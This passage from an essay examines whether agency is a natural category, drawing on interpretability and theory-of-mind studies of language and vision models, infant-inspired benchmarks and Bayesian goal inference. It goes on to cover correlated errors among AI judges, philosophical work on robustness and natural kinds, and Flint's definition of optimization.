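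The study also shows that information can be decoded from a model well before the model uses it to produce its output. The two kinds of verb were already clearly separated at the input to the first layer, before the model had combined them with the rest of the sentence. A component in that layer was among the most important in the circuit, but it had little direct effect on the final scores. Later layers had to turn information about the verb into a preference for one kind of noun.

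Punzo and colleagues tested generalisation by changing the sentences, the expected answers, or both. The new answers were names instead of ordinary nouns. The ranges below cover the four models.

| What changed | Accuracy of the original circuit | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.33–0.95 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Expected answers | 0.69–0.89 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.05–0.52 | 0.84–0.94 |

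The full models still did well when both changed, so they must have relied partly on connections outside the original circuits. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for this behaviour rather than a general circuit for animacy.

The result is even weaker evidence about agency, because only nouns for people counted as animate. Dogs and robots were not among the expected answers, so a model with a category for people and none for agents could have done equally well. The four circuits also had a similar layout, with an important component in the first layer and the strongest direct effects on the answer in later layers. That doesn't establish a shared mechanism. All four models are transformers, and the researchers did not work out what the components calculate, so two components in the same position could be doing different things.

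### A foolish diamond

Stories about objects that behave like people are a harder test, because a model cannot pass by memorising which nouns are usually animate. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) used stories from an earlier experiment on people's brain responses. In one, a nurse consoles a crying oar after a boating accident. People are surprised when the oar is first mentioned, but by the third mention they respond to it much as they do to a sailor in the same story.

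Hanna and colleagues measured language models' surprise at each word by how low a probability the models gave it. The models' surprise dropped sharply after the first mention, as people's did. But in most models the oar was still reliably more surprising than the sailor at the third mention, and only the largest models had adapted as fully as people.

The drop could have come from repetition alone, since language models readily copy words that have already appeared. The researchers also tested words that were new to the story. After reading about a diamond that eats erasers and likes to sing, a model had to complete "The diamond was quite" with either "foolish" or "valuable". Across 60 such stories, the large models gave the adjective that suited the character a higher probability more than 90% of the time. Without the story, they favoured the adjective that suited the object.

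The models can apply what they know about characters to things that are not normally alive. Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024), in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they asked models including GPT-4 to rate their surprise from 0 to 30. Such ratings are less direct evidence than probabilities. However, the diamond talks, sings and tells jokes, as objects in children's stories often do. A better test of goal attribution would be a story in which the diamond's only human behaviour is to keep finding new ways to reach the same place.

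### Information that does not reach the decision

A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), describes studies in which simple classifiers recovered a story character's beliefs from a language model's internal activity. When the researchers pushed the activity along the direction a classifier had found, the model's answers about false beliefs changed substantially, which is evidence that the model uses this information. The classifiers worked better on larger models, but even a very small one contained accurate information about what an all-knowing observer would believe, which may only require keeping track of the facts. Nguyen also reports that language models often fail when a familiar test is changed slightly, so the ability did not generalise reliably.

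A model can state the relevant information correctly and still fail to act on it. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine models a table with three coloured blocks. A partition hid one block from a person on the far side. If the hidden block was the largest and the person asked for "the largest block", the person must have meant the larger of the other two.

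The nine models correctly identified which blocks the person could see 71% of the time, but they chose the right block to move on only 12% of trials. On 78% of trials they chose the block the person could not see. Seven models never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. All seven models that the researchers retested did well when the partition no longer hid anything from the person, so the instruction itself was not the problem. Accuracy in choosing a block rose to 59% when the models first had to say what the person could see. Several models therefore had the information available but used it to choose a block only after stating it.

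### Goals in a world of moving shapes

Unlike a language model, a network that learns only from moving shapes gets no help from human statements about goals. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests such networks on versions of experiments psychologists have used with infants. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each test shows the network eight short scenes of a shape, then two possible endings, one of which breaks the expectation an infant should have. The network passes if its largest prediction error is higher for the unexpected ending, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

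One of the networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested learned by predicting the next frame of a video. It trained on thousands of episodes in which agents took efficient paths, kept to their preferred objects and unlocked barriers, but the tests combined these elements in new ways. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) nearly solved the benchmark with a model that had the concepts of agent and goal built in.

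| What the observer should expect | Video network (%) | Model with goals built in (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes to its preferred object in a new place | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| A newcomer need not share the first agent's preference | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| An agent may choose the other object if its favourite is out of reach | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| An agent takes a shorter path when a barrier moves or disappears | 99.2 | 94.9 |
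| Only an agent that has been efficient before will be efficient now | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The video network scored 99.2% on a version of the barrier test, apparently by learning that shapes take short paths whatever they have done before, rather than by attributing goals as infants do. Infants stop expecting efficiency from a shape that has been taking needless detours, but the network did not. It also tended to predict that an agent would go to whichever object was nearer, even after eight scenes in which the agent had chosen the other one.

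A second network, which predicted the agent's actions instead of video frames, scored 26.3% on the preference test. This is well below chance, because the network predicted that the agent would return to the old place. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, report that a 2023 study found the same error when it compared networks directly with infants. In that study, the networks often predicted that agents would return to the same location, while the infants expected them to go to particular objects.

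The networks seem to have learned to use an agent's past choices to predict its preferences, but only in familiar conditions. They did well on practice episodes in which both objects were right next to the agent, and failed when the agent had to travel further. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the longer scenes may have been the problem. The researchers tested predictions without examining the networks' internal activity, so information about the preferred object might still have been decodable from it.

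The failure also does not show that networks need language to represent goals. The video network was small, and it only watched the shapes. It never had to compete or cooperate with them, so it gained little from representing their goals. A network that plays against other agents would gain much more, because winning could depend on predicting what they do.

### Models that start with goals

Tan and colleagues' model assumes that every agent has a preference among the objects and some degree of efficiency, and it estimates both from the eight scenes. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for two objects, weighted as if the agent had already chosen each once. After the agent chooses the red object eight times, the model gives red a probability of 9/10 on the next trial. It still gives a new agent a probability of 1/2 of choosing red, so it passes the second test in the table.

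Its estimate of efficiency, β, determines how likely the agent is to make a good move:

P(move) = exp(β × value of the move) / sum of exp(β × value) over all possible moves

A move's value falls by one for each extra step in the rest of the journey. When one of two moves leads to a path one step longer, an agent with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 2 takes the shorter path 88% of the time, and one with β = 5 takes it 99% of the time. After a shape wanders, the model lowers its estimate of β and so does not treat a later detour as improbable.

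This success shows that the concepts of goal, preference and efficiency are enough to pass the tests. It is not evidence that a learner would discover these concepts, because Tan and colleagues supplied them, along with the rules of the grid and the exact position of every object.

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, extended this approach to animations like Heider and Simmel's. Two shapes move among walls and loose objects, and viewers judge what each shape wants and whether the two are friendly, neutral or hostile. Their model, SIMPLE, generates possible goals, strengths and attitudes towards the other for each shape. It then simulates how the shapes would move under the laws of physics, and gives more weight to the possibilities whose simulated paths come closest to those in the animation.

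People identified the correct goal 78% of the time and the correct relationship 89% of the time. SIMPLE was about as accurate overall, and its confidence correlated with people's judgements at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. All the alternatives had correlations below 0.6, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (a 2025 model trained on text and pictures) and SocialGNN (a network the researchers had trained on similar animations).

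The approaches differ on tugs-of-war, in which two shapes pull the same object in opposite directions. The shapes move together, much as they would if they were carrying the object. SocialGNN never labelled these scenes as hostile, and usually labelled them as cooperative. SIMPLE detected that the jerky movement did not fit a shared destination, and classified the relationship correctly in 91% of the scenes. But it identified the shapes' exact goals in only 59% of them, compared with 76% for people, often because it inferred that one shape was only trying to obstruct the other.

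### Whether a network finds the category by itself

Treger and Ullman tested more directly whether a network would discover a useful distinction between animate and inanimate things. They made simple scenes out of icons, in which an actor moved to one of two objects and the objects then swapped places. A person, an animal or a hand then followed the object to its new place, while something like a suitcase went back to the same place as before. One network received an extra label saying whether the actor was animate, and the other did not. The first network still had to learn what the label implied.

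With the label, the network soon predicted every move correctly. Without it, accuracy levelled off at about 80% after training on 320 scenes and 87% after training on 1,280. The gap was larger for new actors. Their scenes included an earlier choice by the same actor, so a network could in principle have inferred the actor's rule and applied it to the next pair of objects. The network with the label again reached 100%, but the one without it reached only 65%.

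The labelled network had an advantage because the label showed which of the experimenters' two rules would apply. The unlabelled network's result is more informative, because it had enough information to work out the rule and usually did not. This counts against the idea that any learner will quickly form a category just because it would help with prediction. More experience did narrow the gap. In another version, where each animate actor first moved by itself, the unlabelled network's accuracy rose from about 60% to 85% as the training set grew. A network might therefore find the category eventually, but need far more examples than one that starts with it.

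### Current vision-language models

The largest networks were trained on far more data, including billions of pictures with captions. Treger and Ullman tested eight vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, on a video version of Woodward's experiment without training them for it. In half the videos, a living actor such as a girl or a dog went to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushed something like a ball towards one of them. The two objects then swapped places, and the model had to choose the more likely next picture. Two hundred adults did the same task.

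Accuracy alone can mislead here, because a model that always predicted that the actor would return to the same place would be right whenever the object was a ball and wrong whenever it was a girl. A more useful measure is how often each observer predicted that the actor would follow the object when it was alive, compared with when it was not.

| Observer | Living actor follows the object (%) | Pushed thing follows the object (%) | Difference (points) |
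|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 | −12 |

The four stronger models all distinguished the two kinds of actor, two of them about as sharply as adults or more sharply, while the other four models did not. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer for 94% of the pushed things, but mainly because it usually predicted a return to the same place, whatever was moving.

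This is a clear improvement, but it concerns familiar agents. The models could recognise a girl or a dog from the picture and recall that girls and dogs have preferences, and the pendulum appeared only with the pushed objects. Treger and Ullman did not test the models on a plain box that moves by itself, though infants will attribute a goal to such a box.

Zhang and colleagues also showed their nine models twelve short animations of moving triangles, which provide less to recognise. Psychologists have long used these animations with adults. In some, one triangle tricks or coaxes another, in some it chases or follows the other, and in the rest both drift about. The models described what happened, and other language models scored how much intention each description contained, from 0 to 5. The average score was 0.9 for the drifting animations and 2.0 for chasing and following, but only slightly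 higher, at 2.3, for tricking and coaxing. Typical adults average 4.3 for tricking and coaxing.

The models were at a disadvantage because they saw each animation as a grid of 16 still pictures, not as a video. None of the nine models ranked tricks above chases and chases above drifting when the pictures were unnumbered, but five did when numbers showed the order. When the researchers reversed the order for four of the models, the average scores for the tricks hardly changed, whereas adults judge such films differently when they run backwards. This suggests that these four models relied more on how the triangles were arranged than on how one event led to another.

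*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave still newer models a broader test, using photographs and real videos. The 25 models were asked about things that a scene implies but does not show, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus. Social questions, including those about what people intend or believe, were the hardest category for 21 of the models. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 46.1% correct, while people scored 89.1%. Progress has been fast, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.3%.

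A model can answer a question about someone's intentions wrongly because it misread the picture, even if it understands intentions well. Guo and colleagues sorted the failures on questions about people's mental states and attributed 39% to a missed visual clue, 22% to mistaking who or what was in the scene, and only 23% to misjudging the intention itself. Models also did better when they had software tools for inspecting the pictures more closely. Claude Fable 5.1 gained 22 percentage points on the social questions with these tools.

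## When agreement between observers is evidence about the world

Human adults, infants, great apes and several recent AI models all expect at least some familiar things to follow an object to a new place. This agreement is stronger evidence about the world the more independently the observers reached it. If they all got the category of agents from one source, their agreement is little better as evidence than the view of any one of them.

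### What independence requires

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, define independence relative to a hypothesis. The hypothesis here is that the category "agent" is natural, meaning that the world gives a wide range of learners a reason to form it. Let E₁ and E₂ be the findings that two observers have the category. The findings are independent if:

P(E₁ and E₂ | natural) = P(E₁ | natural) × P(E₂ | natural)

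P(E₁ and E₂ | not natural) = P(E₁ | not natural) × P(E₂ | not natural)

Someone who knew whether the category was natural would then learn nothing about one observer by testing the other. This is the mediation condition again, with the truth of the hypothesis as the latent variable.

The second equation is harder to satisfy. Stegenga and Menon report an objection by the philosopher Schupbach that when a hypothesis is false, something else may explain why one source supports it, and may also explain why the others do. Five such explanations apply to agency.

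| What observers may share | How it could make them agree | Observers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Relatives inherit the same way of detecting agents | Neural networks |
| Culture | Adults teach children what to describe as wanting something | Newly hatched chicks |
| Human text and pictures | A network copies the category from people's descriptions | Animals |
| Bodily scale and needs | Creatures that hunt, hide and compete have to predict the same things | Networks without bodies, unless their data come from people |
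| A tester who already has the category | The tester chooses scenes and scores that suit the human division | None so far |

### What a common source costs

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer has a 0.9 probability of representing agents if the category is natural and a 0.3 probability if it is not, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Each independent observer who represents agents multiplies the odds that the category is natural by 0.9/0.3, or 3. One such observer raises the probability that it is natural to 0.75, two raise it to 0.90, and three raise it to 0.96. If all three copied one source, they count as one observer and the probability stays at 0.75.

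Usually nobody knows whether observers had a common source. The next table shows what happens if there is some chance that they all copied the same source.

| Chance of a common source | Three observers agree | Ten observers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.99998 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With even a 10% chance of copying, ten observers provide no more evidence than three. Even if the category is natural, each independent observer has a 10% chance of lacking it, so all ten would have it only 35% of the time. Perfect agreement among many observers is therefore a sign that they had a common source.

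Real observers fall between these extremes. Counting human adults as the first observer gives a probability of 0.75 that the category is natural. Infants could have inherited the category from the same ancestors, so if it is not natural and adults have it anyway, infants might have it with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3. Their agreement then raises the probability only to 0.79. Chicks are more distant relatives, but they would probably prefer things that look alive whether or not "agent" is a natural category. If the probability that they do is 0.9 when the category is natural and 0.8 when it is not, their agreement brings the figure to 0.81. A language model would learn about agents from human writing in either case, so it adds almost nothing. On these guesses, these four observers together provide less evidence than two independent observers would.

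If an independent observer lacks the category, the odds fall by a factor of seven (0.7/0.1), which outweighs one agreement and nearly cancels two. The video network that failed most of the infant tests was more independent of people than a language model is. But the figure of 0.9 is meant for capable learners with a reason to predict agents, and would be too high for that small network.

### Models that make the same mistakes

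Where researchers know the right answers, they can measure how dependent language models are on one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and calculated how strongly their errors were correlated. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

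effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two styles of instruction, had a ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a ρ of 0.56 and were equivalent to about 1.4. Mixing models of different ability increased independence more than using models from different companies, which helped little. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8.

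*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same ability. Some items being hard for everyone explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's overall accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar dependence in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people's.

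*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models also agree more when they are wrong, so growing agreement among better models does not necessarily mean that they are approaching the truth. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

None of these experiments tested agency, and nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for it because there is no answer key for what counts as an agent. But the results are a good reason to treat several language models that agree about agents as one or two independent observers, even before considering how much they learned from people.

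### The argument from robustness

Scientists often trust a result more when different methods lead to it. The philosopher William Wimsatt called things robust if people can detect, measure or produce them in several independent ways, and he took robustness as a criterion for what is real. If three methods each have a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. Eronen's *Robustness and Reality* defends a more modest claim, that robustness gives people a reason to believe something is real, and that this reason gets stronger with more independent methods.

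Eronen's example comes from vision research. In the 1960s, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from hundreds of cells in cats' retinas and found three that tracked the overall level of light, but they thought it risky to call these a separate type. Much later, other researchers identified rare retinal cells with the same behaviour by staining them for an unusual pigment, recording from them while the normal light receptors were blocked, and disabling genes. Biologists now have no serious doubt that the cells exist.

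The same reasoning misled biologists about the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. It appeared under both light and electron microscopes, in cells preserved in several ways. According to Stegenga and Menon, the evidence all depended on a shared technique for preparing samples, and most biologists now think that the preparation created the structure. But a shared step does not make the conclusion false. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues used six kinds of evidence to argue that genes are made of DNA. Critics pointed out that every test relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained some protein. Avery's conclusion was correct, even though the critics had found a real weakness in the evidence.

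Experiments on agency also share a step, since someone who already distinguishes agents from other things designs the scene and decides which response counts as recognising one. In Woodward's experiment, for example, the hand can return to the same toy or the same place. An observer who divided up the scene in some third way would seem to be guessing. If every experiment tests for the human category, researchers will notice observers who have it and miss those who have a different but equally useful one.

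Using very different methods does not guarantee independence either. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each feature among the others, so each clue alone favours a suspect from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others. Together, the clues favour someone from elsewhere by 2 to 1, although nothing links the hair test with the blood test.

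The responses of chicks and spiders to walking figures could combine in a similar way. Together they are better evidence for a category of jointed bodies than for a general category of agents, even though each alone might seem to slightly support the general category.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treats unreliable sources as consistently biased in one direction rather than random. This suits the study of agency, because an observer who sees goals everywhere will keep seeing them in repeated tests. In his model, varied evidence is still generally better, but more independence does not always mean stronger support.

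Stegenga and Menon argue that agreement, even between perfectly independent observers, only raises the probability of a hypothesis. Showing that the thing in question is real takes a further argument. The figure of 0.96 in the example depends entirely on how likely observers would be to have the category if it were not natural, which nobody has measured.

### A mistake that many societies share

People in many societies have explained storms and illness by the purposes of gods, spirits or ancestors. Scimex's *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events* describes an analysis of historical accounts of 114 societies. Supernatural explanations of disease appeared in 96% of the societies, of food shortages in 92% and of natural hazards in 90%. Such explanations were less common for events with an obvious human cause, appearing in 82% of societies for murder, 67% for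 warfare and 26% for theft. An earlier version of the study, *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social*, covered 109 societies and found that common cultural ancestry could not explain the difference between natural and social events.

Germs and air pressure explain epidemics and storms without purposes, so the societies' agreement does not show that purposes lie behind them. Counting each society as a separate observer would make the evidence seem overwhelming, but the societies were only partly independent in culture and shared the same biology. The researchers link their results to a human tendency to see intention in nature. If the same tendency makes people see goals in dogs, agreement about dogs could be equally uninformative.

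We can tell the cases apart by checking whether the supposed goal helps with prediction. Someone who thinks that a dog wants a ball can predict where the dog will go when the ball is moved or the path is blocked. Thinking that a storm is angry gives no comparable help, and someone who relies on it will predict the weather less well than someone with a barometer. People who share this mistake may still have a sound concept of purpose and be misapplying it, just as people who see a face in a cloud have a concept that works well for real faces.

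### Convenient concepts and joints in nature

A sceptic can accept that observers independently find the category "agent" useful and still deny that it marks a division in the world. Scholz makes this kind of objection to a theory by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, in which a concept is natural if it suits the minds that use it. Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions in a space where similar things lie close together. A natural concept's region has no gaps, so any colour between two greens is also green. He and a colleague later added that a natural concept should take little effort to use.

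These criteria exclude contrived concepts such as "cat or electron", but not orcs or gods, which are as easy to learn and remember as tigers. Agreement between minds could therefore show only that minds find the concept convenient. Appealing to evolution does not remove the difficulty, because natural selection favours concepts that help creatures survive, whether or not those concepts match how the world is divided. Human colour categories, for instance, do not follow divisions in the physical spectrum.

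The world still limits which concepts are useful. Scholz contrasts two regularities that people learn by acting. People eat spaghetti with a fork and spoon mostly by convention, whereas their inability to carry a long rod sideways through a narrower opening depends mostly on the rod and the opening. Concepts based on the second kind of regularity are more plausibly natural. Scientists design measurements to find regularities that depend as little as possible on the person measuring.

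A dog finding another route to its ball is more like the rod than the spaghetti. It happens whatever the observer believes, and a concept that ignores it will lead to worse predictions. But this limit still allows more than one useful concept. "Things that get round obstacles", "things that might chase me" and "things I can bargain with" would all save the observer effort, but they would include different things.

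### Needs that observers share

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain agreement by what observers have in common. An Umwelt is the part of the world that a creature can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans cannot, but they do not see red. On this account, two systems form similar representations where their senses, aims, resources and surroundings overlap, and different ones where these do not overlap. The differences are often useful adaptations, so they do not show that one system has learned less than the other.

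Bosch and colleagues argue that today's neural networks share a human Umwelt, the world as humans experience it. People took the photographs used to train vision models, mostly in places where people live, and named the objects in them. Language models learn from what people thought worth writing down. These networks may therefore resemble one another and human brains because they all learned about the same human-scale world, and because of similarities in design that exist even before training.

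*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that the simplest explanation for the resemblance between biological and engineered systems is that they all have to predict efficiently with limited resources. It reasons that engineered systems would not keep rediscovering what evolution found first if the resemblance were an accident of either biology or engineering. This argument would be strong if the two groups had learned separately. But a network trained on human photographs and sentences learns from the results of biological perception, so it could pick up an accident of human biology from its data.

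Bosch and colleagues do not deny that some representations may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation provide very different information, yet each can reveal a solid object in an animal's path. Similarly, any creature that something else might eat, obstruct or help could come to recognise agency.

A category may be real even if observers agree on it because they share needs. A dog chases a ball over metres and seconds. A bacterium in the dog's gut has no use for the fact that the dog wants the ball, and an observer that recorded only the average temperature of each continent would find no sign of it. Neither would be wrong about the dog, which would still be pursuing the ball. A storm that seems angry, by contrast, isn't pursuing anything.

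The two explanations make different predictions about a learner that had no interest in dogs but now has to keep them away from its food, and can observe them closely. If people's category depends on shared needs, the learner should start to predict dogs by their goals. If the category is a shared error, the same need and good data should not lead the learner to it. When an observer fails to recognise agents because it has no reason to predict them, the failure is little evidence against a natural category, although it does narrow the range of learners for whom the category is natural.

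### Which learners to compare

The most informative comparison would use learners with different data, bodies and objectives, and test them all on the same unfamiliar cases. Bosch and colleagues point out that researchers have covered little of this range. In most studies, researchers compare two families of network design, use still photographs of human surroundings, and train the networks to name objects or do a few related tasks. Bosch and colleagues suggest adding other designs, senses such as smell and echolocation, limits on energy, and physical bodies.

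To test this for agency, researchers might give one group of learners only video and another only echoes. Some learners might control large, slow bodies and others small, quick ones. Some might have to escape pursuers, others compete for food, and others only map the ground. Researchers should change only the senses, the bodies or the tasks at any one time, to tell which one matters. They should also include untrained networks, to find out how much agreement comes from the networks' design alone.

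The test cases should separate agents from things that usually resemble them: a plain cube that finds new routes to a target, a puppet with jointed legs, a machine that drives itself in a straight line, and a plant. The researchers would then move the target or remove a barrier and record what each learner expected. They would also need to see how the learners grouped the cases when they weren't told which groups to look for, since a test with only two answers could hide another way of dividing them.

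If learners with different senses, bodies and objectives all grouped the cube with animals that pursue things, and expected it to take the new short route, it would be hard to explain their agreement by something they had in common. If only learners that had to escape or compete agreed, the category would be natural for creatures with those needs. If learners of the same design agreed regardless of their experience, their design would be the likely cause.

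People would still have to provide the learners' surroundings. If a programmer wrote separate rules for agents in a simulation, the simulation would already contain the division that the learners were supposed to find. Recordings from places nobody designed would reduce this problem. For example, a learner could learn from echoes recorded in a pond where some things swim after food and others only drift.

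## What agreement would allow when defining agents and optimizers

Suppose learners with different senses, bodies and objectives all grouped the same things together as agents. A scientist defining "agent" would still have to decide whether to treat that grouping as the standard her definition has to match or as a set of samples to investigate. The choice matters whenever her findings about the samples conflict with people's judgements about them.

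### Two ways to define a word

Someone who treats judgements about cases as the standard will propose a definition, look for counterexamples, and adjust the definition until it fits. She might start with "an agent is anything that moves by itself". The wind-up toy car meets this definition, so she requires instead that an agent reach the same outcome from many starting points. The ball in the valley does this, so she adds that an agent must use information about its surroundings. The thermostat does that too, so she must either accept it as an agent or change the definition again. At every stage she relies on her own sense of which things are agents, and hopes other people share it.

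Philosophers have long studied knowledge in this way. In one example, a driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts and correctly believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers judge that he doesn't know it is one, and have looked for a definition of knowledge that excludes his belief.

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) argues that philosophers should study knowledge itself instead of people's concept of it. He compares this to collecting samples of an interesting stone to find out what they have in common. The collector starts with obvious cases and does not need to know what makes them a kind. A few of her samples may turn out to be something else, and even her most central beliefs about the stone may be false. She is studying whatever kind most of the samples belong to, and she learns about it by examining the stones.

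On this account, judgements about cases matter most at the beginning. Nobody could start collecting examples without them, but once a good theory exists, an earlier judgement carries little weight unless the theory supports it. Kornblith points out that intuitions about knowledge have changed. Descartes thought knowledge required certainty, but scientists later made lasting discoveries without it, and hardly anyone now thinks it is necessary.

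Kornblith also points out that untrained collectors who sort stones in the same way may do so because they share background beliefs, such as that hardness matters and size does not. Their agreement does not show that they are free of such beliefs. The same is true of observers who agree about which things are agents.

Cases that could never occur also matter less on this account. A collector does not need a category for stones whose colour and hardness could never occur together. A list containing a suitable response to every possible situation might behave like an agent without working anything out, but if no such list could fit in the universe, a scientist can define "agent" without deciding whether the list would be one.

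### Whether the second method changes the subject

Critics object that someone who follows Kornblith's method may end up defining something other than what they set out to define. Kornblith quotes the philosopher Frank Jackson, who argues that people change the subject when they abandon what is most central to defining it. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, thinks that a scientific account of knowledge must have a good deal in common with the ordinary concept. If a biologist announced that agents are really systems that use up fuel, so candles are agents, most people would say that she was using the word for something else.

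Kornblith replies that people can keep referring to the same thing while their beliefs about it change greatly. They have done so with gold, because their use of the word is still connected to the original samples. He adds that nobody expects chemists to begin by describing popular ideas about chemistry. In the chapter *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), he argues that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, and that this is what people have always been referring to when they talk about knowledge.

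The reply works only if the samples have something important in common. Kornblith accepts that if cases of knowledge were as unrelated as ships, shoes and sealing wax, we should conclude that there is no such thing as knowledge. The biologist's definition is wrong because it picks out a common feature that is not the important one. Dogs and people both use fuel, but we grouped them together because they find new routes when something blocks their way, and using fuel does not explain that.

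The two methods may be closer than this dispute suggests. *Philosophical Concepts as Natural Kind Concepts* defends using judgements about cases, arguing that philosophical concepts resemble natural kind concepts and are not built around mental definitions. If "agent" is such a concept, people could be good at recognising agents without being able to define them, and their judgements would be useful evidence about what agents have in common.

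### Four steps from agreement to a definition

Agreement between observers could help to support four conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. People can pick out the same examples of agents by pointing.
2. The clearest examples stay the same as people learn more.
3. One underlying property explains what those examples have in common.
4. A formal definition should follow that property even where it conflicts with intuition.

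Each of these requires an extra premise. Pointing requires that observers respond to the same feature of the examples. Someone who points at a dog could be pointing out an agent, an animal or something furry. If she adds a chess program as another example, and says that a tree and a wind-up toy car are not examples, she rules out "living thing" and "thing that moves by itself". Adults widely agree that people and other animals are examples, but it is less certain that all observers group them together because these animals pursue goals.

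The examples are stable only if people would still agree on them after learning more. Many people once counted whales as fish, and a survey at the time might have found that category well established, but it changed as people learned about whales' lungs and ancestry. Learning how something works can also change whether people treat it as an agent, as when engineers stop thinking of a thermostat as wanting anything. The central examples seem more secure, since neuroscientists study how brains work and still treat one another as agents.

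The claim that one property explains the examples is justified only if rival explanations fail. Dogs and people both have goals, but they also both have nervous systems and descend from a common ancestor. A scientist would have to show that pursuing goals explains something about dogs and people that those other similarities do not, and that it explains the same thing in systems without a nervous system.

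Kornblith's account of knowledge faces a similar difficulty. In a review that shares the title of Kornblith's book, *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, Roth objects that reliability, unlike the atomic structure of water, is not a single property that a scientist could find. It only describes how well a system works in a certain environment, and reliable systems may have no physical feature in common. Roth also doubts that attributing knowledge to animals improves predictions. Ravens sometimes distract a hawk and steal its egg, but an observer who had noticed that ravens do such things could expect this without attributing knowledge to them.

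Saying that something can reach a goal in many different ways also describes how well it works, so agency is open to the same objection. Fulda offers a possible answer in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left or right when the gazelle does. An amoeba hunting a smaller cell makes comparable adjustments without legs, eyes or a brain. Fulda treats agency as a universality class, a term from physics for systems that behave alike on a large scale although their parts differ. If what scientists learn about pursuit in cheetahs helps them predict amoebas, the shared pattern explains something even without a shared mechanism.

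The last conclusion depends on what the definition is for. The philosopher Joachim Horvath argues that even if knowledge is a natural kind, the concept of knowledge need not be a natural-kind concept. A jeweller, for example, could use "gold" for any yellow metal that does not tarnish. Real gold would still be a natural kind, but discoveries about its atoms would not oblige her to use the word differently. A scientist building a theory usually wants her terms to follow the underlying property, but a court deciding whom to blame might not.

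Research on observers can therefore establish that people share examples of agents and that these examples are stable. To find a property the examples have in common, scientists would have to study the dogs, cells and programs themselves. Even if two learners were guaranteed to be able to translate each other's latent variables, they would not know from this which variable the word "agent" should name.

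### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

A shared category of agents would not settle what an optimizer is, even though agents seem to be the clearest examples of things that optimize. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* shows why. It requires a system to keep heading for a few target configurations, despite disturbances, from anywhere in a larger set of configurations that Flint calls the basin of attraction.

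Flint's simplest example is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly changes x by a small amount to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable. With Flint's settings, the basin extends up to a guess of about 22. Above that, the program overshoots further at every step and never settles.

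A bottle cap fails this test, although it keeps water molecules in the small space inside a bottle. The molecules start inside and stay inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

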